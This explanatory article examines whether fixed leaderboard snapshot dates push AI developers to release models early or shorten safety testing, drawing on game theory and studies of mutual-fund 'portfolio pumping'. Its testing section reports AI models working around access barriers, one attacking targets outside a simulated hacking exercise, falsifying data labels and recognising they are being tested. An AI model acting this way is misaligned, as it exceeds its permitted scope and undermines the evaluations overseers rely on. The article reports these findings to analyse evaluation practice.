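# Fixed ranking dates and their effect on AI model releases and safety testing

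## How AI models are tested, released and ranked

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many smaller companies) release new models every few weeks, and public rankings compare them. A high rank can win a developer press coverage and customers. Most rankings change whenever new results come in, but some people check them on dates known in advance, and a developer that wants to rank high on such a date has a reason to release its model in time. The concern is that it then releases the model earlier than it otherwise would, or spends less time looking for dangerous behaviour before the public gets access. How plausible this is depends partly on what a developer does between the end of training and release, and on how long a new model takes to appear in a ranking.

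### From the end of training to public release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers most of the steps. A system card, which some developers call a "model card", is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.

A developer's own staff use a new model before the public does. OpenAI set conditions on this internal use of Astra because it had concluded that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which abilities call for which safeguards. A model at that level can, given the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra first had to pass alignment tests, which examine whether a model keeps to what its users and developers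 permit. OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period before more staff could work with it as a coding agent.

In pre-deployment testing, a developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, misuse and unwanted behaviour before releasing it. Developers use the ability checks to decide which safeguards the model needs. To check for misuse, testers send the model hostile requests, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that try to get round its training to refuse. Checks for unwanted behaviour examine what the model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. In one such check, OpenAI gave models office tasks with a barrier in the way, such as an access error. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. A model may do well on a test it has practised, but OpenAI wrote this one after it had finished training Astra. OpenAI also used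 each model to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. Its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol.

Computers do much of the testing and can rerun existing tests quickly. People do the slower work of inventing new tests, examining unusual results, changing the model or its safeguards, and testing again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and hardening the system against them. A developer in a hurry could save time by leaving out new tests or doing fewer rounds of fixes and retesting, and the list of tests in the model's system card might look much the same.

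External evaluators are private or government organisations, separate from the developer, that test a model. They can find things the developer did not think to look for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. When OpenAI published the card, the institute could not say how far this explained the attacks and was still running experiments to find out.

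Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, including two days of high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the "limited evaluation window", Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

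External testing seems to be the easiest step to shorten. Evaluators need a nearly final model, so they cannot start until late in development, and the developer controls both when their access begins and when the model launches. But a three-day testing window does not show that a deadline cut the work short, because security or cost could also explain it.

The developer then decides whether to release the model, and to whom. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of the jump in its abilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

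If the release goes ahead, the system card lets outsiders judge what the developer checked. A developer can publish an incomplete card on time and finish it after the release. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release and revised it on September 9, 22 and 29. Some revisions were routine, such as appendices on new products. Others were relevant to understanding the launch. OpenAI explained more fully how its alignment tests related to training, and corrected health scores from a misconfigured test.

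In a staged release, the developer opens a model to selected users first and to the public later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to The Next Web (2026). Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that the head start was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A developer can shorten this stage or use it to continue testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it first showed to a small group of partners at the US government's request. A stage can also become permanent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A model may therefore have more than one release date,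 and it matters which one a ranking counts.

### How a rolling leaderboard works

A rolling leaderboard is a ranking that its operator updates continuously, with no closing date. One of the best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which by its own account began as a research project at UC Berkeley. A visitor to the site types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

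Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess. The method gives each AI model a score R such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the formula is:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400))

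Software finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes a more general version of this method that allows extra terms. Arena uses such terms to correct for known biases, such as some voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left.

The gaps at the top are small. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly feature by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the table for November 16–22, 2026, with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1513. By the formula, Carbon would win about 52% of its decided votes against Neon and about 56% against Kimi K3, a Chinese model in 22nd place with 1488 points. Because such gaps can lie within the margin of error, Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's raw rank, showing the best and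 worst places consistent with the uncertainty. IT Home also tells its readers to treat differences within the margin as ties, although its headline gave Neon third place.

A model can also drop in rank without getting worse. A week earlier, IT之家 ranked Meta's Muse Wonder third with 1511 points. On the next list it had the same score but was fourth, because Neon had entered above it. Changes in method also shift scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison inside ordinary chats, and warned that adding older votes of this kind would move some scores slightly.

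A new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before its score is stable enough for Arena to list, according to the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of work, and a model can reach them at different times. OpenAI announced Astra on September 3. Arena added it to the web-development leaderboard on September 5, to the one for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) on September 8, and to the text leaderboard on September 11. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9, first appeared in IT Home's overall table in the week of November 16–22. A developer that wants a model on the text leaderboard by a particular date would therefore do well to launch it a week or more earlier.

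Developers can shorten the wait for a score by testing models on Arena before release. Arena lets them enter unreleased models under codenames, collect votes, and see the results privately. They may test several variants and may withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete, but they cannot withdraw a public model once Arena has begun testing it. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) describes an anonymous image model that appeared on August 12, 2025, two weeks before Google released it. When a developer releases a model it has tested this way, Arena can use the earlier votes for a score that it marks as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

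A developer can get a public score before general release if it opens the model to direct chat on Arena and publicly commits to full release within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. A developer that finds a safety fault during those two weeks and retrains the model to fix it could therefore lose its place on Arena.

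### Snapshot dates and competitive checkpoints

One day matters more than another on Arena's leaderboard only when someone outside Arena decides to read the rankings that day and act on them. IT Home's feature, for example, appears on Mondays and covers the week that ended on Sunday, so a model that reaches the leaderboard on a Sunday can be in the news the next day, while one that arrives on Monday has to wait a week. The end of that week is a snapshot date, which is a date, known in advance, on which a ranking or score is read and recorded. Missing this one matters little to a developer because another comes seven days later. Snapshot dates could matter more if they are less frequent or if money depends on them, as with prediction markets that pay out according to Arena's rankings at a stated hour.

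Developers also face competitive checkpoints, which are moments of comparison set by events, such as a rival's launch or a developer conference, rather than by a ranking's calendar. One came in early September 2026. Arena added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to its text leaderboard on September 2, and OpenAI announced Astra the next day, saying it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. The timing does not prove that either company changed its plans because of the other. OpenAI had been preparing Astra for a long time and had delayed it earlier in the year over its cyber abilities, as The Next Web reported.

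Whoever reads a ranking on a fixed date can change the date, keep it secret or average the scores over a month. None of these steps would remove the pressure from a rival's launch, which may also come with little warning. The two pressures are easy to confuse in the record, because a launch shortly before a ranking date may also come shortly after a competitor's.

### Two claims about dates

One claim is that snapshot dates, the fixed dates on which a ranking is read, lead developers to release models on different days than they otherwise would. Another is that they lead developers to test models less before deployment than they otherwise would.

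Suppose a ranking will be taken from Arena's text leaderboard on June 30. A developer finishes testing a model on June 20 and had planned to launch it on July 10, after three weeks of marketing. To leave time for votes to come in, the developer drops most of the marketing and launches on June 22. The model is released eighteen days earlier than planned, with the same testing.

Suppose a developer must launch a model on June 22 because it has booked a conference. It planned to give external evaluators the final version on June 8. To place higher when the ranking is read, it spends another week tuning the model to win votes, so the evaluators receive it on June 15. They now have one week instead of two, even though the launch date hasn't changed.

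A fixed ranking date can affect a model's release date and its safety testing at the same time, which is hard to see from outside. If training overruns by a week but the developer keeps its June 22 launch date to be included in a ranking snapshot, it has one week less for testing. The launch appears to be on schedule, although without the snapshot it would have moved to June 29. A cluster of launches just before snapshot dates would therefore support the claim that ranking dates affect releases, but only a record of when testing began and ended, and what the testers did in that time, could settle whether they affect testing.

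## Why a fixed date could change what a developer does

A high rank can bring a developer press coverage, customers, staff and investment. On a rolling leaderboard, a developer whose model arrives a day late loses one day at the top. With a fixed ranking date, the same delay can make the developer lose all of these benefits until the next ranking, which may be months away.

### Three ways to meet a date

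A developer might change what it shows by tuning a model to win votes, or by testing several variants privately on Arena and releasing the one that scores best. Fund managers do the equivalent, known as "window dressing", when they change what a fund holds or shows just before a reporting date to make the report look better.

A developer can also release the model earlier than planned. If the ranking counts limited releases, the early release can be to a small group. The developer can also cut testing.

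A fixed date threatens testing mainly when training finishes late, because a developer will probably try the easiest response first. Suppose a model needs 30 days of testing after training and another week to collect votes. If training ends 50 days before the snapshot date, the developer has almost two weeks to spare and can meet the date by trimming its marketing. If training ends 27 days before, only 20 days remain for testing, and the developer must either cut ten days of testing or miss the date.

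### What ten days of testing are worth

Whether the developer cuts those ten days depends on how much risk they would have removed. A simple formula for the chance that a serious flaw survives t days of testing is:

p(t) = p0 · exp(−t/τ)

Here p0 is the chance that the model has such a flaw when testing begins, and τ measures how slowly testers find it. Every τ days, the chance that a flaw remains undetected falls to about 37% of what it was. The formula treats a flaw as equally easy to find on every day of testing. Software engineers use the same form for bugs. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* gives the chance that a particular bug survives t random tests as e^(−Et), where E is larger for bugs that are easier to find.

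Suppose, purely for illustration, that p0 is 0.2 and τ is 20 days. Cutting testing from 30 days to 20 raises the chance that the model still has a serious flaw from 4.5% to 7.4%. If a flaw would cost the developer $300 million and everyone else $3 billion, the cut costs the developer about $8.7 million on average and other people about $87 million. A rank prize of $25 million makes the cut worthwhile for the developer, although the combined expected harm is almost four times the prize.

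The developer benefits from the cut if it raises the chance of winning the prize by more than about 35 percentage points, even if winning is still not certain.

A smaller prize might be enough if the developer had already chosen the testing time that minimized its own costs. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate a rule by the software researchers Goel and Okumoto that testing should continue until another day costs more than it saves. In the example, a day of testing around day 30 saves the developer about $0.67 million in expected losses. If a day's delay costs it the same amount, 30 days is its best choice. Cutting ten days would then also save $6.7 million in delay costs, which reduces the net cost of the cut to $2 million, and a prize above that would justify it. By the same rule, a developer that bore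 the full $3.3 billion would test for about 78 days, and one that lost $3 million or more for each day of delay would not test at all.

The exponential formula is least reliable for long periods of testing. Anderson shows that when a system has many bugs, some much harder to find than others, its failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to testing time, much more slowly than an exponential. If the chance of a serious flaw in the example followed that pattern from 4.5% at day 30, it would be 6.7% at day 20, so the ten-day cut would cost the developer $6.7 million instead of $8.7 million. The difference is larger for extra testing. After 60 days, the chance of a flaw would be 2.2%, compared with 1.0% under the exponential formula.

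The effect of cutting testing time also depends on who loses it. Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, yet someone else may quickly find several bugs. Cutting ten days from an external evaluator's time could therefore leave more flaws undiscovered than cutting ten days from staff who have been testing the model for weeks. Developers also need time to fix the flaws they find. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains that the Goel–Okumoto model assumes engineers fix each fault instantly and perfectly, but an AI developer may have to retrain its model and test it again.

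### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers, A and B, face the same date and figures. If neither cuts testing, their older models compete and each has an even chance of winning the $25 million prize. If both cut, their new models compete and the chances are still even. If only one cuts, its new model wins. The table shows each developer's expected gain after subtracting the $8.7 million cost of cutting.

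| | B tests for 30 days | B cuts to 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for 30 days** | A: $12.5m; B: $12.5m | A: $0; B: $16.3m |
| **A cuts to 20 days** | A: $16.3m; B: $0 | A: $3.8m; B: $3.8m |

Whatever B does, A is $3.8 million better off if it cuts, and the same is true for B. If both cut, however, their chances of winning stay the same, each gains only $3.8 million instead of the $12.5 million it could have had, and other people face about $174 million in additional expected harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did.

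More competitors do not always lead to more cuts in testing. If three developers all cut their testing short, each can expect a third of the prize, or $8.3 million, which is slightly less than the cost of the cut. In this example, two of them would cut testing short and the third would test for the full 30 days.

Repeated ranking dates can make it easier for developers to test fully. Suppose each of two developers tests fully for as long as the other does, and cuts testing short at every later date if the other ever does. Testing fully is then in each developer's interest if each values the next date at least 31% as much as the present one. But this works only if each can see what the other did, and a rival may never learn how long testing lasted, even though the launch date is public.

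Lack of trust may also be a problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends the profits of both. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. The paper cites a public discussion in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would also pause. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be hard to enforce.

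The ranking example can give the same result under different assumptions. Suppose a flaw costs the developer $500 million, so that cutting testing costs it $14.5 million, and a developer loses another $5 million in customers if it alone misses the date. Each developer would then lose $2 million by cutting testing if the other tested fully, but gain $3 million if the other also cut. Credible assurances could be enough to keep both testing for 30 days.

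For most launches, the prisoner's dilemma seems the better description, because a flaw in one chatbot rarely threatens the whole industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months later, presents another model that supports this distinction. At low levels of shared risk, racing is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and at high levels racing is not an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it.

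### Why effort moves to what is measured

A developer can also neglect testing without deciding to cut it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how this happens when someone has several tasks but is rewarded for only some of them. Their best-known example is paying teachers according to test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what is on the test.

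In one economic model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. The worker divides a limited amount of attention between tasks. If an hour of either task is equally tiring, the worker spends it on the one that earns more. When only one task earns a bonus, the worker gives the other no attention, even if the bonus is small.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home building. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finishes on time, but courtesy and attention to detail are harder to measure. They show that if the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time. This result depends on their assumption that people will do some work for a fixed wage and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. They suggest that bonuses for punctuality are more common in commercial construction because buyers there can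 specify and check quality.

Their model also gives a rule for how large a bonus should be when it draws effort away from something that cannot be measured. The best bonus for a measured task is proportional to

B1 − B2 · C12/C22

where B1 and B2 are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C12 is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C22 is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring. The more the tasks compete for the same effort, and the more valuable the unmeasured one is, the smaller the bonus should be.

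An AI developer has a similar problem. A ranking measures whether its model was available on the date and how much people liked it, but not how hard the developer looked for dangerous behaviour. The developer can use the same engineers and computing power to test the model or to tune it for votes. One difference is that no single person or group sets the reward for ranking well. It comes from the separate reactions of customers, journalists and investors, none of whom can easily reduce it to protect testing. The developer still has some financial reason to test, because it loses money if a flaw comes to light. But the rank is visible immediately, and that loss is uncertain and comes later.

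Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to protect an unmeasured task. An employer can weaken the reward for the competing task or give the two tasks to different people. A developer could separate the tasks by having a different team test its models and not judging that team on launch dates. The testers could then focus on testing, but they might still run out of time, because the people who set the launch date would still decide when testing ends.

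### When rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

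Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

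s = µ/(e·n)

If this is 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety. When there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, both choose complete safety. They also choose complete safety if µ is 2 or more, because capability then matters so much that skimping on precautions gains them little.

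When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level s depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e, so a leader with a close rival is less careful than one that is far ahead. This is relevant to AI rankings because they publish models' relative standing and often show very small gaps at the top.

Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster was least likely when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, but they assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck and found that public information was riskier than private information only when a small lead made victory very likely. A ranking read on one day may not meet that condition. A lead of a few points is enough for first place,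 but luck decides much of the outcome when the gap is within the margin of error.

The comparison with AI rankings has other limits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster harms all the teams equally. In the worked example, people outside the company bear ten elevenths of the harm, so the developer has less reason to be careful. On the other hand, the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model happens only once, and the winner gains a technology that could transform the world. A rank prize is much smaller, and there is usually another ranking date.

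Their model also has no date in it. All the pressure comes from rivals and would remain without any rankings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI labs, with each month of head start multiplying a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If two labs are level and one gains ten days, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to about 50.6%. In the ranking example, the same ten days raise it from 50% to 100% if the other developer tests fully. For a prize of the same size, a fixed date makes a few days far more valuable.

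But the prize for leading the industry may be much larger than any prize for rank. Gan simulates three labs during a period in which AI speeds up its own development until it surpasses human scientists. When the labs compete freely, they finish this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure that Gan takes from another group's scenario. If they chose a common pace, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. The risk would be 12% if arriving early did not help a lab win the prize, and 33% if the labs still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger from its own research. These results depend heavily on the assumed inputs, but they show how rivalry could put safety under great pressure even without a ranking date.

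*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Unsafe moves earned more immediately and advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers capped this risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. There was no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these last analyses, and companies have lawyers and reputations that participants in a game do not. Still, the findings suggest that a developer may react more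 to a rival's launch than to its own estimate of the risk.

### When the effect disappears

In the worked example, a single developer has no reason to cut ten days of testing if the rank prize is below $8.7 million. With two developers, the threshold is $17.4 million, because cutting testing raises each one's expected gain by only half the prize. The prize is the difference in value between being in this ranking and waiting for the next one, so it is small if the next one is a week away. Averaging scores over a month would also make any one day less valuable. The prize may also be small for low-ranked developers, since among investment funds, those near the top tend to have the most to gain from a higher rank.

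A date also has little effect on a model that is far from ready. With a prize of $25 million, a single developer in the example would be willing to cut testing from 30 days to about nine, but no further. If meeting the date would require a deeper cut, the developer does better to miss it, and then has no reason to hurry until the next date approaches.

The incentive also disappears if the developer bears enough of the harm. If it had to pay the full $3.3 billion for a flaw, the ten-day cut would cost it about $95.5 million, far more than the prize. A single developer would keep testing if a flaw cost it more than about $864 million, or 26% of the total. With two developers competing, about 13% would be enough. This works only if the developer expects to pay. A developer that would go bankrupt before paying, or that thinks nobody could trace the harm to its model, would still have a reason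 to cut testing.

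## What funds, banks and firms do at reporting dates

Researchers know much more about how fixed dates affect investment funds, banks and sales staff than about how they affect AI developers. The closest comparison may be mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Newspapers and rating companies rank these funds by their returns up to the end of a month, quarter or year. Because funds also publish their value every day, researchers can compare a fund's value on the ranking date with its value on the days around it.

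### Higher prices on the last day of the quarter

A US mutual fund calculates its value each day from the closing prices of the shares it holds. A manager who buys more of those shares just before the market closes on the last day of a period can push up their prices, and so the fund's return for that period. This practice is called portfolio pumping, and US regulators regard it as illegal. When prices fall back the next day, the new period starts with a loss, so the manager has only moved some of the return from the new period to the old one.

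Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002), in *Leaning for the Tape*, looked for this pattern in nine indices of fund returns from July 1992 to July 2000. The indices group funds by the size and type of company they invest in. From each index's daily return, the researchers subtracted the return of funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They then estimated this equation:

R = b0 + b1·YEND + b2·YBEG + b3·QEND + b4·QBEG + b5·MEND + b6·MBEG + error

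R is the index's excess return on a day. The other variables in capitals each equal 1 on one kind of day and 0 on all others. YEND marks the last trading day of a year and YBEG the first. QEND and QBEG do the same for the other quarters, and MEND and MBEG for months that do not end a quarter. The coefficient b1 is therefore the extra return on the last trading day of the year, compared with an ordinary day. If managers pump, b1 and b3 should be positive, and b2 and b4 negative.

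The table covers funds that invest in growth companies. Each cell gives their extra return, in percentage points, on the last day of the period and then on the next trading day.

| Size of companies held | Year-end | Other quarter-ends | Other month-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +1.74, then −0.96 | +0.87, then −0.83 | +0.28, then +0.06 |
| Medium | +1.57, then −0.78 | +0.69, then −0.82 | +0.26, then +0.06 |
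| Large | +0.37, then −0.33 | +0.15, then −0.17 | +0.04, then +0.04 |

Carhart and colleagues estimate that the inflation in share prices over a year's four quarter-ends totals about 0.5% for funds that hold shares in large companies and well over 2% for funds that hold shares in small ones. Shares in small companies trade less, so a few purchases can move their prices further.

At month-ends that do not end a quarter, prices rose slightly but hardly fell the next day. This counts against the innocent explanation that regular payments into retirement accounts moved prices, because those payments would affect every month-end. Another innocent explanation is that investors sell losing shares to cut their tax bills, but they do so at the end of the year, which would not explain a rise in March, June or September.

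In daily data on 2,829 funds from 1985 to 1997, about 80% of funds beat the S&P 500 on the last day of the year, and 37% did so the next day. At other quarter-ends, 62% beat the index on the last day and 40% did so the next day.

Much of the rise came just before the market closed. In the last half-hour of trading in the year, shares in the smallest fifth of companies gained about 1.1% more than usual. The number of trades in the last half-hour of the day was 17% above normal at year-ends and 14% above at other quarter-ends, but only 2% above at other month-ends, which could be chance.

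Pension funds or hedge funds could have done the buying instead, which would have benefited every mutual fund that held the same shares. Carhart and colleagues therefore looked at the shares held by the top tenth of mutual funds each year. Around year-end, the rise and fall in those shares was 0.51 percentage points larger than in other shares of similar size and past performance. This makes it likely that mutual fund managers were involved, although the researchers had no record of who placed each order.

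### Which funds have most to gain

Managers might pump up the prices of stocks they hold to get past a benchmark, such as the year's return on the S&P 500. If so, unusually many funds should finish just above the benchmark and unusually few just below it. Carhart and colleagues checked 15,541 annual returns from 1985 to 1998 and found no such pattern around the index: 86 funds finished 0.1 percentage points below it, 81 matched it and 74 finished 0.1 points above. They also found no significant jump at a return of zero.

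Company profits do show such a jump. Earlier research that Carhart and colleagues cite found that unusually many firms report earnings just above analysts' forecasts. Funds may behave differently because beating the S&P 500 does not seem to bring them significant new money.

Investors put most of their new money into the funds with the best returns, so a small rise in rank brings in more money near the top than in the middle. A leading fund also has little to lose by raising this year's return at the expense of next year's, because it is not especially likely to lead again. Carhart and colleagues found the largest swings among these funds. On the last day of the year, the top 5% of funds beat the S&P 500 by an average of 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The next day, the top funds trailed the index by 0.64 points and the rest by 0.35.

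Later data make it less certain that top-performing funds always pump the most. Kim (2020), in *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, notes that a study covering 1992 to 2015 found more pumping among low-performing funds.

Kim studies Morningstar's fund ratings, which are the closest match to an AI ranking with a snapshot date. Morningstar, a research company, rates funds from one to five stars at the end of each month. The top 10% receive five stars and the next 22.5% receive four. A fund that climbs from the 89th to the 90th percentile can therefore gain a star and attract a large inflow of money.

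Kim estimated where each fund stood just before the last trading day of the month. Funds close to a cut-off earned between 0.006 and 0.014 percentage points more on the last day than funds further away, and lost part of that gain on the next trading day. The effect was stronger around the cut-off for five stars, where the reward is greatest. It was also stronger for funds with less than five years of returns, whose ratings are easier to change.

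These differences are tiny, but there is good evidence that the ratings caused them. In June 2002 Morningstar stopped ranking all US share funds together and began ranking them within smaller groups. Kim recalculated the ranks with the new groups for the years before the change and the old groups for the years after it. Being near a cut-off in these recalculated ranks made no difference to a fund's last-day return. Managers seem to have known which cut-offs applied to them and roughly how close they were.

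### Changing what a fund appears to hold

Funds must also publish lists of their holdings. A manager who has had a bad quarter can buy shares that have recently risen and sell those that have fallen, so that the list looks well chosen. It is puzzling that this form of window dressing would work, because investors can also see the fund's poor return.

*Window dressing in mutual funds*, by Agarwal, Gay and Ling, explains window dressing as a bet that the fund will do well between the end of the quarter and the publication of its holdings. US funds can wait up to 60 days to publish. If the fund does well in that time, investors may think the manager has become better at choosing shares. If it does badly, they are more likely to suspect that the manager changed the holdings to look good.

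One measure of likely window dressing takes what a fund would have earned if it had held its reported stocks for the whole quarter and subtracts what it actually earned. If the reported stocks would have returned 8% after costs but the fund returned 3%, the manager probably bought some of the winners late. A separate measure compares a fund's rank by return with its rank by the proportions of winning and losing stocks in its reported holdings.

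In 59,060 quarterly reports from 2,623 funds between 1998 and 2008, the funds that were likely window dressing to look better tended to have poor past returns and little skill. They attracted more new money than other funds when they did well during the delay, and less when they did badly. They also traded more and had higher trading costs, which their investors paid, and their later returns were worse.

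By contrast, *The Year-End Trading Activities of Institutional Investors* (Hu, McLean and colleagues, 2014) examined records of actual trades and found no sign that institutions were more likely to buy past winners or sell past losers at the end of a quarter or year. The data covered 1999 to 2010, according to a summary by Ang (2014).

Both findings could be true. Agarwal and colleagues point out that they claim only that some funds window dress, and that Hu and colleagues' records combine the trades of all the funds one company runs. The trades of a few poor performers might not show up in those totals. The studies also looked at different dates, because a fund reports by its own financial quarter, which may not match the calendar quarter. Pension funds may window dress too. *Institutions and the turn-of-the-year effect* (Lynch, Puckett and Yan, 2014) found that they sold unusually large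 amounts of small, poorly performing shares in the last trading days of December.

### Selling less instead of buying more

Hu and colleagues also gave a different explanation for why prices rise at year-end. Institutions bought less than usual, but their selling fell even more. When they did buy, they tended to choose shares they already owned a lot of, which is consistent with pumping.

An earlier draft, *Tape Painting* (2008), covers more than 300 institutions a year from 1999 to 2005 and compares their trading on the last day of each month with their average over the month's last five days. Relative to other month-ends, the average institution sold 17% less on the last day of a quarter and 33% less on the last day of a year. At year-end, 78% of institutions sold less than their five-day average, compared with 64% at other month-ends. Institutions caught up on their selling early in the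 next quarter.

This casts doubt on last-minute buying as the main cause of the price rise and fall that Carhart and colleagues found around the date, but it does not overturn the finding itself. The two studies cover mostly different years, and managers may have bought more aggressively in the 1990s, when they had less reason to fear an investigation.

A manager who holds back a sale pays no extra trading costs, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the manager delayed the order to affect a price. A regulator would have the same trouble proving why an AI developer left out a safety test.

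### What changed when regulators took notice

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, set up a task force on pumping before it had brought any cases, InvestmentNews reported in *SEC probing funds for ‘portfolio pumping’*. The SEC filed its first fraud charges against a fund manager for pumping in June 2001, according to *Portfolio Pumping and Managerial Structure* (Patel and Sarkissian, 2021). Two months later, it fined two investment firms, ABN Amro and Oechsle International Advisors, $200,000 each for employing a manager who had pumped. It also fined the manager $75,000 and suspended him for a year.

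In *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds*, Duong and Meschke (2020) found that pumping increased between 1997 and 2001 and then dropped sharply. They measured it by how far share prices rose and fell around quarter-ends at companies where mutual funds owned much of the stock. They think the drop most likely happened because academic and media attention led to pressure from investors and action by the SEC. These all came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the fines alone reduced pumping.

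Some managers seem to have found less visible methods. Wang (2024), in *Portfolio pumping in mutual fund families*, studied companies that run several funds. An ordinary fund can buy shares that one of the company's "star" funds already owns, which raises the star's return without a suspicious trade by its own manager. After 2002, the star funds that received the most help of this kind had inflated quarter-end returns. In a 2017 draft, Wang found no evidence of this help before 2002, when star funds appeared to inflate their own returns.

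The draft estimates that, after allowing for returns, the funds that helped most also received 1.8% (about $24 million) more new money in the next quarter than those that helped least. Wang suggests that the companies steered money to these funds, for example by advertising them more. This evidence is indirect because the quarterly holdings data do not show on which day a fund bought its shares.

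Kim also found that before mid-2002, funds seeking higher Morningstar star ratings pumped mainly at the ends of quarters and years. Afterwards, this pumping was stronger at other month-ends, which attracted less attention, and was no longer significant at quarter-ends.

Patel and Sarkissian found strong evidence of pumping in a study of 3,929 funds from 1992 to 2015. Year-end inflation was 45% lower in funds run by teams than in those run by one manager, and it fell further as teams grew. Funds that switched from one manager to a team had year-end and quarter-end returns 50–65% lower than similar funds that did not switch.

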